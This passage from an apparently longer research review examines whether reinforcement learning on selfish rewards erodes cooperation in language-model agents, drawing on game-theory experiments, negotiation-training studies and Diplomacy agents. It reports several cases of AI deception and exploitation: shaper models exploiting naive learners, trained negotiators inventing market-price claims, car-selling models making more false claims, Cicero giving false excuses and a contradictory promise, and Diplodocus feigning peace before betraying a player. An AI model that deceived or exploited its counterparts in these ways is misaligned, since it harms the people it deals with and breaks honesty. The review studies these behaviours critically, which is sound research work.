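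The self-play result is weaker evidence for cooperation out of self-interest, because Lee and colleagues gave both agents a shared reward, the average of their payoffs. They also used small policies, so their results do not show that the method would work for language models.

### What the cooperation depends on

Piche and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time. The table shows the average points per round that the resulting models earned when playing copies of themselves, across three seeds.

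| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier copies as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison within groups of games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the Advantage Alignment term, every run became greedy in all three games. The algorithm's other two parts each mattered in only one game. In Split No-Comm, playing against earlier copies of itself kept the model from becoming greedy. In Trust-and-Split, where scores depend heavily on the hands and messages, the model barely improved unless the algorithm compared games with the same random deals.

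The results also depend on β. In the derivation by Duque and colleagues, β describes how strongly the partner's choices follow its expected returns. Piche and colleagues instead chose β by trying three values and keeping the smallest that reliably led models away from greedy play. That value was 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split. When β was too large, models could increase the added term by making their own results worse, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

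A critic could say that the designers built in the cooperation through this tuning. The reward is still selfish, but someone had to recognize cooperation in each game and adjust the algorithm until it appeared. Supporters can reply that the trained models' behavior still makes sense for a selfish agent, since the new learner did best by cooperating with them. The tuning is a bigger problem when designers cannot tell what cooperation would look like.

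The method has worked with only one family of language models. When Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3 7B Instruct in Trust-and-Split, with the prompt and settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs diverged. After about 400 training steps, the model's choice of words became much more random and its output malformed. They did not adjust the settings for Olmo, which may explain the failure. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) reports that another shaping method improved behavior in controlled mixed-motive games, but that in games with hidden roles it was sensitive to the size of its updates and the quality of its estimated returns.

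### Shaping used for exploitation

A player that can influence what its partner learns can teach it to cooperate or to accept being exploited. Garcia Segura and colleagues found both outcomes with ShapeLLM, a method that adapts M-FOS to language models. They trained one copy of gemma-2-2b-it as a shaper and another as a naive learner, which updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, based on its total points, so it was rewarded for points it won by changing what the naive learner had learned. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of each combination of moves.

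In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper exploited its opponent almost completely. It first sharply reduced its own cooperation, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. This worked whether the opponent initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The extra information in the prompt was not enough to explain the result, because when a naive learner received a similar count for the current episode, both players still ended up defecting.

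The outcome in other games depended on the payoffs. The table shows average points per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each, on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so the players cannot cooperate. In chicken, the shaper forced its opponent to swerve. In the stag hunt, the shaper did best when both players hunted the stag, and it led its opponent to do so.

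Garcia Segura and colleagues also got a shaper to produce mutual cooperation in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, but only after they raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 points to 6. The opponent kept the ordinary payoffs and earned 2.86 points per round. A selfish learner can thus learn to cooperate from a partner that gets extra reward for mutual cooperation. But the shaper needed that extra reward, which supports the view that the reward decides the outcome.

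Advantage Alignment led to a better result in the prisoner's dilemma partly because both players were copies trained by the same method. ShapeLLM paired a shaper with a naive learner, which could not shape the shaper in return. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test two shapers against each other.

### Cooperation through varied partners

An opponent cannot change a model's frozen weights, but the model may still adapt to its partner within a game. Weis and colleagues argue that this adaptation can lead selfish agents to cooperate without a special shaping algorithm. They used small recurrent networks, with a hidden state of 128 numbers, rather than language models. These networks could base each move on the whole history of the game.

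In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives its partner 2. They tested the argument in stages.

**Varied partners teach adaptation.** Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against fixed strategies drawn at random. Each strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent did not know which strategy it faced, but it learned to identify the strategy from its partner's moves during the game and switch to the best response.

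**Adaptation makes an agent vulnerable to extortion.** A new agent, trained against a frozen copy of this one, learned to extort it by cooperating just enough to make the partner's cooperation worthwhile while keeping the larger share of the gains. Suppose the extorter cooperates 70% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates earns 0.4 points a round to the extorter's 1.3, whereas a partner that always defects soon earns nothing. An agent that adapts to its own advantage therefore does better by cooperating, even on bad terms.

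**Mutual extortion leads to cooperation.** Next, Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other. If both played the 70% strategy, their cooperation would soon die out, because each would sometimes defect and neither would forgive. But each would have an incentive to cooperate more. An agent gives up 1 point by cooperating, but this makes its partner 70 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round, which gains the agent 1.4 points on average. In the experiment, both agents became more cooperative, first within games and then across training as their weights changed.

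The full experiment combined these pressures by having agents play against both other learners and random fixed strategies. The fixed strategies kept the agents adapting, which made them open to extortion by other learners. Mutual extortion then turned into cooperation. Early in training, the agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and became more cooperative later in it. They mostly defected against fixed partners whose strategies were unlike tit-for-tat, so they had not learned to cooperate with everyone.

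This account also explains why cooperation disappeared when Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start of each game what kind of partner they faced. The agents no longer had to infer this from the partner's moves, so a learning partner could influence them less.

The argument is less secure at the stage where extorters learn to cooperate with each other. With the standard learning method, pairs of extorters at first became more cooperative, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Results were more stable with the full mix of partners. Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could work in large models, which already adapt to the text in their prompts, but they did not test this.

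### Past copies and varied partners

When Piche and colleagues removed the Advantage Alignment term, their models became greedy even though about half of their opponents were earlier copies. This result does not necessarily contradict the argument above, because one model's past versions may vary little. If training moves steadily toward greed, the stored copies range from weakly cooperative to greedy, and perhaps none of them reciprocates strongly enough for cooperation to earn more reward than greed.

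Some random strategies reciprocate. With the payoffs used by Weis and colleagues, cooperation is worthwhile if it makes the partner at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round. Suppose a strategy reacts only to the other player's last move, and its probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection are each drawn at random between 0 and 1. One in eight such strategies will react this strongly. An agent that meets them regularly can learn when cooperation is worthwhile and learn to defect against the others.

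Piche and colleagues' experiments also differed in using language models, different learning algorithms and games of ten rounds instead of a hundred. Ten rounds leave an agent little time to work out what kind of partner it has and then benefit from knowing it. The lack of variety, the shorter games or something particular to language models could explain the greed.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the prisoner's dilemma with the Advantage Alignment term switched off. In one group, models would play only against current copies of themselves. In the other groups, half of the opponents would be earlier copies, random fixed strategies or models from separate training runs. Each group would train on both short and long games. Researchers would then test every model against partners that were not in its training, including tit-for-tat, a constant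 defector and a new learner trained to exploit it.

GRPO would need to compare games played with the same partner. Otherwise, it would reinforce whatever a model happened to do when it drew a generous partner. If the models learned to cooperate only when trained with random strategies or separately trained partners, variety would be the likely cause, and naive training might be enough to produce reciprocity in language models. If they still became greedy in long games with varied partners, the process that Weis and colleagues found in small networks would not carry over to this language model, at least under GRPO.

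## Negotiation: whether harder bargaining means less cooperation

The cases for erosion, reward design and reciprocity all depend on whether models still cooperate after training, which is hard to judge in a negotiation. A model that starts refusing low offers may have become less cooperative or may have learned to bargain competently. Measuring joint welfare helps to distinguish the two, because a tougher negotiator can take a larger share of the gain from a deal without reducing the total.

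### Dividing a gain of 60

Suppose an item costs a seller 40 and a buyer values it at 100. Economists call these two limits reservation prices, and each party usually knows only its own. At a price p, the seller gains p − 40 and the buyer gains 100 − p. The price cancels out when the two gains are added:

(p − 40) + (100 − p) = 60.

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
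| Sale at 50 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Sale at 70 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Sale at 90 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A seller that learns to get a price of 90 instead of 70 takes 20 from the buyer, but their combined gain is still 60. They lose that gain only if they fail to agree, so over many such sales it averages 60 times the deal rate. In Trust-and-Split, however, greedy claims reduce the combined gain because they give coins to the player who values them less.

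A selfish seller may still accept losing some deals to get a better price. Suppose an item is worth 40 to the seller and 100 to the buyer, and the seller closes 95% of sales when it asks for 70 but only 75% when it asks for 85. Asking for 85 raises the seller's average gain from 28.5 to 33.75, but lowers the buyer's from 28.5 to 11.25 and joint welfare from 57 to 45. The seller gains more by asking for 85 as long as it keeps more than two-thirds of the deals it would have made at 70.

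However, more deals are not always better. If the item costs the seller 100 and the buyer values it at 40, a sale at any price leaves the pair 60 worse off in total, so they should not trade.

When a contract has several terms, joint welfare can also change while the deal rate stays the same. If fast delivery costs the seller 5 and is worth 20 to the buyer, including it raises the joint gain from 60 to 75. The seller can then charge more and still leave the buyer better off. Negotiators call this kind of trade logrolling, where each side gives up something that costs it little in return for something it values more.

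### Sellers trained against frozen buyers

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) used GRPO to train four of Google's Gemma 4 models, ranging from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, as sellers. The models negotiated contracts with seven to ten terms. Buyer and seller had opposed interests on some terms, such as price, and could trade concessions on others (logrolling). The reward was the seller's own utility, from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best. A failed negotiation scored −0.3, and there were small deductions for malformed or lengthy play.

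The training buyers were frozen copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Tabacof and Joglekar then tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers it had not trained against, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. The table shows results before and after training.

| Size | Deal rate | Seller's utility per deal | Joint welfare per deal | Joint welfare, failures counted as zero |
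|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 93.9% → 90.9% | 0.469 → 0.496 | 1.162 → 1.177 | 1.091 → 1.070 |
| 4.5B | 99.7% → 99.7% | 0.431 → 0.455 | 1.144 → 1.168 | 1.141 → 1.164 |
| 12B | 100.0% → 99.8% | 0.525 → 0.590 | 1.171 → 1.178 | 1.171 → 1.176 |
| 31B | 100.0% → 100.0% | 0.542 → 0.620 | 1.197 → 1.202 | 1.197 → 1.202 |

The last column multiplies the deal rate by the published joint welfare, which appears to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If so, joint welfare fell only for the smallest model, by about 2%.

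The smallest seller gained almost nothing in return. Its average score, which includes the −0.3 for each failure, was 0.422 before training and 0.424 afterwards. It got better terms when it closed a deal, but lost enough deals to cancel the benefit. When Tabacof and Joglekar tripled the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the same model closed 94.8% of its deals and earned 0.501 from each. So the selfish reward did not make the lost deals inevitable. The researchers trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

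For the two largest models, training at the original learning rate mostly changed how the seller and buyer split the gain from a deal. In scenarios where the seller closed a deal both before and after training, the 31B seller gained 0.078 and its buyers lost 0.072, while the 12B seller gained 0.065 and its buyers lost 0.057. Neither model's change in joint welfare was distinguishable from zero.

With the tripled learning rate, sellers of every size increased joint welfare per deal, by between 0.023 and 0.042. The 31B seller gained 0.080, while its buyers lost only 0.039. It named specific terms in its opening message in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26%, and finished in about seven turns instead of ten. It still made concessions, and its final contracts were worth 0.135 less to it than its opening proposals. In this case, the seller demanded more at the start and also reached deals with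 higher joint welfare.

The penalty for failure probably helped keep the deal rate from falling. In the earlier example, asking for 85 instead of 70 adds 5.25 to the seller's average gain but raises the chance of failure by 20 percentage points. A penalty of more than 26.25 per failed sale would make 70 the better price. A designer can therefore discourage failed sales without rewarding the seller for the buyer's gain.

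### Firm language and missed meetings

Firmer language is weaker evidence of lost cooperation than a lower deal rate. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on six negotiation and scheduling tasks with a method they call SocialRL. They used proximal policy optimization and rewarded the model only for the outcome it obtained for the user it represented. For the secondhand-goods and job-contract tasks, they analyzed the language of versions of the model that had first been trained to imitate examples. The researchers do not name the opponents used in training.

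The table shows the share of messages with firm language, such as "final offer", and with polite language.

| Task | Firm, before → after | Polite, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing camping supplies | 1% → 11% | 16% → 59% |
| Buying secondhand goods | 3% → 23% | 53% → 51% |
| Agreeing a job contract | 2% → 43% | 35% → 40% |
| Deal or No Deal | 2% → 2% | 8% → 36% |

Imitation alone had brought firm language to only 3% for secondhand goods and 7% for job contracts, so reinforcement learning accounts for most of the increase. But the model also got better at Deal or No Deal, where its score rose from 0.583 to 0.656 without any increase in firm language, so it can evidently protect its interests without saying that it refuses to concede.

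Hua and colleagues report no joint gains and give agreement figures for only two of the tasks. In Deal or No Deal, 0.5% of the trained model's games ended without a deal, compared with 4.5% for a version that had only imitated examples. They do not give this rate for the original model.

In another task, Marketplace, the model acts as a buyer and scores the share of the available gain it captures, or zero if there is no deal. Its average score rose from 0.174 to 0.838 during training. A deal scores at most 1, so at least about 84% of negotiations after training must have ended in one. If every negotiation succeeded both before and after training, the change would correspond to the price in the sale above falling from about 90 to 50.

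Much of this improvement came from avoiding a basic mistake. Before training, the buyer revealed its limit or budget in 62% of opening messages, and its opening offer averaged 96% of the most it would pay. After training, it almost never revealed its limit, and its opening offer averaged 36% of that limit. Keeping the limit private made the buyer a more competent negotiator and did not require it to lie.

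The trained model apparently reached fewer agreements in the calendar task, where it has to arrange a meeting for its user with someone who prefers different times. After training, 74% of games ended with a meeting, down from 92%, while the share that secured the user's best available time rose from 16% to 38%. The 92% and 16% figures come from a model trained on Marketplace, which Hua and colleagues used as a stand-in for the model before calendar training, so the fall in agreements may differ for the original model.

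This loss is unsurprising because the reward is zero both for the available time the user likes least and for no meeting at all. The model therefore has no reason to accept the least-liked time, even though refusing may deprive the other person of a useful meeting. If the user would rather meet at an inconvenient time than not meet, the reward also fails to represent the user's own interests.

### When reinforcement learning restores lost deals

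Imitation can make a model hold out too long, and reinforcement learning can correct this. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to buy and sell single items. The models first learned to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as it negotiated with itself, then trained with GRPO against a frozen GPT-4.1.

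The reward included the model's share of the available gain, which ranged from 0 to 1 and was 0 if there was no deal. The model could earn up to 1.5 more points for issuing valid commands and making consistent offers. Bergemann and colleagues tested each version on 400 sales in which both sides could gain. They also tested it against OpenAI's o3-mini, which had not been an opponent during training.

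The table shows results for the 14B model as a seller. The shares cover only sales that closed.

| Stage | Deals with GPT-4.1 | Deals with o3-mini | Share with GPT-4.1 | Share with o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.3% | 94.5% | 39.4% | 33.2% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | 41.0% | 51–68% | 51–68% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 95.5% | 40.2% | 37.8% |

The ranges after imitation cover sellers of both sizes and items at different prices. Even at the top of the range, the 14B seller would average about 34% of the available gain over all negotiations with GPT-4.1, including failed ones, compared with 38% for the untrained seller. Imitation had therefore made the seller bargain so stubbornly that both it and its buyers were worse off.

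If a deal is worth 60 to the buyer and seller combined, these deal rates imply an average joint gain of about 58 before training, 30 after imitation and 59 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewarded the seller's own share, but it roughly doubled the joint gain from its level after imitation by restoring lost deals. This contradicts the broad claim that training on a selfish reward erodes cooperation. It does not contradict the narrower claim about social dilemmas, because a seller that fails to reach a deal also loses its own gain.

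Reinforcement learning also made the smaller model more likely to accept bad deals. In 400 other scenarios, the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's value, so no price could benefit both. Against o3-mini, the 8B seller made deals in 4% of these scenarios before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the rise to a reward that assigns a share of zero to both a harmful deal and a sensible refusal. The 14B seller's rate stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

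A tournament of five frozen models also shows that a tough negotiator need not lose deals. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, then conceded enough to close 95.6% of sales and keep 77% of the gain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made the largest concessions as a buyer but captured the smallest share of the gain and had the lowest deal rate. With only five models, other differences between them may explain this pattern.

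### Frozen opponents and learning partners

A model trained against a frozen opponent can learn exactly how much that opponent will concede. Suppose a frozen buyer accepts any price up to 90. A seller trained against it learns to demand 90, and then fails to make any sale to a new buyer who won't pay more than 80. When both sides learn, neither can rely on the other's limit staying the same. But they can still settle on a price that suits only the two of them, such as always trading at 90, and struggle to agree with anyone else.

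Lewis, Yarats and colleagues met a related problem in *Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning for Negotiation Dialogues* (2017), which introduced this approach. They first trained neural networks to imitate human negotiations, then used reinforcement learning to improve their scores. When both negotiators kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language, so the researchers stopped training one of them. The negotiators earned points for good deals, whether or not a person could understand their messages.

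Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, used the same game to compare training against frozen opponents with training against learning ones. They used GRPO to train two Qwen-3.5 models together, rewarding each for its own score. This resembles self-play, except that the two models do not share weights. Each model also played against some earlier versions of its partner. They trained other Qwen models against either a frozen Qwen model or a frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro.

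The table shows agreement rates for the models with 9 billion parameters. None had trained with GLM-5.2, another large Chinese model.

| Trained with | Training partner | GLM-5.2 | Copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Qwen | 89.7% | 79.4% | 56.3% |
| Frozen DeepSeek | 86.4% | 88.4% | 46.2% |
| Learning partner, model A | 97.4% | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Learning partner, model B | 97.4% | 92.9% | 70.6% |

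The model trained against frozen Qwen had mostly learned to beat that opponent. When it reached a deal with Qwen, it got items worth 76% of the whole pool's value to it. In deals with DeepSeek, which it hadn't trained against, its share fell to 32%, yet it reached agreement in only 59.6% of games, far less often than with Qwen.

Models A and B reached agreement more often and still kept much of the value for themselves. In deals with GLM-5.2, they obtained 59% and 67% of their maximum value, compared with 59% for the model trained against DeepSeek. When failed negotiations count as zero, both achieved about 80% of the highest possible joint value with GLM-5.2, compared with about 75% for the model trained against frozen DeepSeek and about 59% for the one trained against frozen Qwen.

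Training with a learning partner did not make the division equal. When models A and B reached a deal with each other, A got 56% of its maximum value and B got 81%. Their 97.4% agreement rate partly reflects habits specific to the pair, because each model agreed much less often with a copy of itself. Competing demands for the larger share might explain why two copies of B fail to agree, but not why two copies of A, which accepted the smaller share with B, failed to agree in 28% of games.

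Jointly trained models with 4 billion parameters also reached agreement more often with unfamiliar partners. The two models agreed with GLM-5.2 in 66% and 59% of games, compared with 43% for the better of the models trained against frozen opponents. But they agreed with each other in only 51.7% of games, so joint training does not reliably produce agreement even between models trained together.

The main comparison does not include the untrained Qwen models, so it doesn't show whether either kind of training made them more or less cooperative. A higher agreement rate also doesn't necessarily mean the models were more willing to agree, because Wang and colleagues count repeated formatting errors as failed negotiations, and Liao and colleagues found that learning the rules explained much of the improvement in the same game.

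Wang and colleagues also trained models to sell cars by phone, counting a call as successful if the seller persuaded the customer to accept further contact through WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Without stored opponents and separate update schedules, joint training collapsed after about 25 iterations and the seller began repeating phrases.

In the same task, a seller trained against a random mix of three frozen models persuaded 64.2% of customers in at least one of three calls. Sellers trained against one frozen model persuaded 78.8% and 84.6%, and the jointly trained seller persuaded 89.6%. Training against more partners therefore does not always make a model adapt well. The three frozen models may have been less useful for learning than the random strategies of Weis and colleagues, which rewarded cooperation to very different degrees.

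Language sometimes deteriorated even when the opponents were frozen. Tabacof and Joglekar trained another 2.3B seller at ten times the original learning rate. More than half of its messages began with "I appreciate", and 92% contained stray fragments of computer code. It scored 0.112 higher than the untrained seller against GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from the same family as the buyers it trained against, but no higher against Claude Sonnet 5. Its deal rate fell to 87.6%, but it took more from buyers in the deals it closed.

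### Which changes count as lost cooperation

If a higher price doesn't prevent a deal, it only changes how the buyer and seller split the gain. Most of the change in the 12B and 31B Gemma sellers at the original learning rate was of this kind. The same may be true of most of the improvement in the Marketplace buyer, though its average score could hide some lost deals. These results may raise concerns about fairness, but they do not show the mutual loss that makes defection harmful in a social dilemma.

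The 2.3B Gemma seller's failed negotiations count as lost cooperation, and so do the missed meetings in the calendar task if both people would have preferred to meet. By the same standard, the 14B Qwen seller cooperated less after imitation and more after reinforcement learning. Refusing a sale that would leave the pair worse off lowers the agreement rate but is not a loss of cooperation.

Joint welfare measures the result of a negotiation, not a model's willingness to help its partner. A more direct test would offer the model two contracts that are equally good for it, but one better for its partner. For example, a seller could choose between contracts that each give it 30 but give the buyer either 10 or 30. If the seller regularly chose the better contract for the buyer before training but not afterwards, and still understood the payoffs, the change would show that it had become less willing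 to cooperate, since skill at getting a good price could not explain it.

False statements need to be measured separately because they may leave joint welfare unchanged. In the task with secondhand goods, imitation raised the share of the buyer's messages that mentioned market prices or comparable items from 3.7% to 29.6%. The model had no information about other prices, so it must have invented some of these claims. If such a claim lowers the price from 70 to 50, the pair still gains 60 in total, but the buyer gets 20 of that through deception.

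Training for sales success also increased false claims in the car-selling task. The 9B seller's rate of false claims rose from 2.5% before reinforcement learning to 8.5% after joint training, and to between 9.9% and 13.5% against single frozen opponents. Joint training raised the 4B seller's rate from 10.3% to 28.6%. Customers also agreed to further contact more often, but some may have agreed because of the false claims.

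## Diplomacy: whether staying close to human play preserves cooperation

Negotiating agents that learn together can drift away from human language, as those of Lewis, Yarats and colleagues did. Designers can limit this drift by penalizing a model for departing from a reference policy, such as a model of how people play. The penalty might also preserve people's cooperative conventions. Most of the evidence comes from the board game Diplomacy, where such a penalty helped agents play well with people. But people also betray each other in Diplomacy, and a penalty for departing from human play preserves that behavior too.

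### A game of unenforceable promises

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centers, and the first player to hold 18 wins. Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, so two allies can take a center that neither could take alone. Players don't have to keep their promises, so a player who expects support may be attacked instead.

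The seven players' final scores in Diplomacy are shares of a fixed total, so no outcome is better for everyone than another. Two allies can both gain by cooperating, but only at the expense of the other five players. Joint welfare is therefore the same whether players stay loyal to their allies or constantly betray them.

In two-player zero-sum games, some self-play algorithms approach a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee is lost when cooperation matters, because a strategy that works for an agent playing with copies of itself may clash with what people expect of an ally. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported an example from a version of Diplomacy without messages in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Their self-play algorithm was superhuman with two players but did poorly in games with several people, because it had learned to play in ways that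 broke its potential allies' norms.

### What a divergence penalty does to cooperation

Let τ(a) be the probability that the reference policy chooses action a, and Q(a) the payoff the player expects from that action. The player chooses its own probabilities π(a) to maximize

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)].

The first sum is the expected payoff. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, whereas earlier it stood for the weight on the partner's score.

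At the maximum, the player can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. The marginal value of each action, Q(a) − λ log[π(a)/τ(a)] − λ, must therefore be the same for all actions. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

The player starts from the reference probabilities and tilts them toward actions that pay more. A small λ makes the tilt steep.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, cooperating earns 1 + q points less than defecting against a partner who cooperates with probability q. The player's own cooperation rate p therefore satisfies

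p/(1 − p) = [τ(cooperate)/τ(defect)] × exp(−(1 + q)/λ).

If the reference cooperates 90% of the time, the ratio in brackets is 9. Two copies of the same player must have p = q, which leaves one equation with one unknown. At λ = 0.5, the solution is cooperation about 37% of the time. At that rate the payoff gap is 1.37, and exp(−1.37/0.5) is about 0.065. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of about 0.58, which matches a probability of 37%.

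| λ | Reference cooperates 90% | Reference cooperates 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 0.4% |

Naive training would end in defection without the penalty, but with it some cooperation survives indefinitely. The amount depends on the reference policy and the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by five has the same effect as dividing λ by five, so a value of λ is hard to interpret without the payoffs.

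With λ = 1 and the 90% reference, the player cooperates 77% of the time with a partner who always defects but only 55% of the time with one who always cooperates, because defecting gains less against a defector. The cooperation that survives is therefore not reciprocity. Against the constant defector, the player averages 0.23 points, while defecting would earn it 1. A reference policy for repeated play can do better if it responds to the partner's earlier moves, since the penalty then preserves some of that response.

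Language-model training uses a penalty of the same form, but it applies to whole replies, and the reference is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. If the payoff depends only on the action a reply contains, the formula still holds for the total probability of all replies that choose that action. A strong penalty would therefore preserve the starting model's cooperation rate, even if that rate comes from a habit of picking the first option. Piche and colleagues used little or no penalty, so their results don't show how much cooperation a strong penalty would have preserved.

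### How Cicero combined imitation with self-play

Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and their colleagues built at Meta, was the first agent to reach human-level play in the version of Diplomacy where players exchange messages, though only part of it learned by playing.

| Part of Cicero | How it learned |
|---|---|
| Dialogue model | Imitating messages from human games |
| Model of human moves | Imitating moves from human games |
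| Policy and value functions | Self-play, with a penalty for departing from human moves |
| Message filters | Mostly by telling human messages from flawed ones |

Cicero's dialogue model had 2.7 billion parameters and learned from nearly 13 million messages in about 40,000 games. It was never trained on the points scored in self-play, and the self-play games contained no conversations because simulating them would have taken too much computation. Cicero therefore provides evidence about reinforcement learning of moves, but little evidence about how such training affects the way a language model negotiates.

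During a game, Cicero first predicted what each of the other players would do. It assumed that they would seek a high payoff while staying close to the moves that people would make in the same position after the same conversation. It then chose its own move by maximizing

payoff of the move + λ log τ(move),

with λ = 0.003. At that setting, a move that people would make ten times as often as another gets a bonus of only about 0.007 on the scale of the value function. Human play thus shaped Cicero's expectations of others much more than it constrained Cicero's own choice of move.

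Cicero's planned moves also controlled its messages. Before writing to a player, Cicero gave its dialogue model its own planned move and a move to seek from the recipient, chosen from those the recipient was likely to accept. Bakhtin and colleagues call this pair of moves an intent. For example, if Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the model might ask Italy for support there. Cicero recalculated the plan whenever it sent or received a message.

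One published example, which shows Cicero's responses to three possible replies, resembles reciprocity. Cicero, playing France, was fighting England and offered to end the conflict. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and pulled back its own fleet as promised. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% probability and attacked first. When England asked Cicero to leave two positions undefended, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place. Cicero predicted human moves partly from the conversation, so its cooperation depended on what England said and on whether England would gain by breaking its word.

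Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022, without telling the other players that they were facing an AI. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the total score, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The five-minute negotiation periods may have helped Cicero, because players had little time to examine odd messages.

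These scores measure skill. The shares in any game add up to 100%, so Cicero's 25.8%, against 12.4% for each of its six opponents, does not show whether those opponents were better off for dealing with it. The league also included no version of Cicero trained without the penalty. The evidence that the penalty helped comes from the earlier games without messages, and it is about how well the agent played with people.

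### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", by which they mainly mean that its messages matched the moves it was planning. Experts who judged messages for 126 game situations found 93% consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board but not the planned moves. A filter then checked for messages that contradicted the plan, and in a separate test it detected 65% of them.

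A message can pass this test and still mislead. Cicero kept recalculating its plan, so a promise that matched the plan when sent could be out of date minutes later. Cicero also planned only the current turn and relied on the model that imitated human play for the moves in later turns, so a promise about next year was not based on a plan of its own.

A further filter removed messages that would lower Cicero's expected score. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes the effect in *AI Finds A Way*. When Cicero planned to attack a player, its candidate messages honestly revealed the attack, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero sent nothing. In the next turn it would often apologize and claim it had not seen the player's message in time. Players frequently accepted the excuse and kept working with it.

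That excuse was false. Zijlstra thinks Cicero picked it up from human games, where people often make such excuses after a silence. The checks compared messages with planned moves, so they didn't cover claims about when a message arrived. By imitating people, Cicero thus learned both a convention for repairing trust and people's dishonest use of it.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI deception*, reject Meta's description, citing Cicero's game records. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea, then assured England that it would help defend that position. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because the agreement with Germany came first. The promise to England may have got past the filter because a promise to help if someone attacks is harder to compare with a list of current orders than a promise to move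 a particular unit.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured Cicero's play more broadly, over about two dozen games with people and more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but struggled with deception and persuasion, and they conclude that it won more through strategy than communication. This is compatible with the example from Park and colleagues, since an agent can sometimes deceive and still be worse at it than people.

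Meta's claim holds only in the sense that most messages matched Cicero's plan when it sent them. This doesn't establish that Cicero kept its promises or told allies what they needed to know. What honesty it had came largely from tying messages to moves and filtering them. The divergence penalty pushed Cicero's moves toward human play, which in Diplomacy includes surprise attacks on allies.

Diplodocus, Meta's agent for the version without messages, also drew heavily on human play. Zijlstra recalls a game in which it entered his territory and then appeared to make peace, repeatedly ordering its units to support his when this had no tactical use. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. The anecdote can't show whether the agent had planned the betrayal from the start. But the signals worked only because Diplodocus used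 a convention that human players recognize, so staying close to human play can help an agent both earn trust and exploit it.

### What later systems measured

Later Diplomacy agents based on language models have mostly aimed to win. *Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that uses no human game data. It plays all seven powers, stores summaries of what happened in memory, and retrieves similar situations in later games, while the language model's weights stay the same. Guan and colleagues report that it outperformed Cicero.

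The designers instruct Richelieu to consider, before it writes a message, whether the other player is lying and whether it needs to deceive that player. Any deception is therefore partly the designers' choice, and isn't evidence that self-play made Richelieu less honest.

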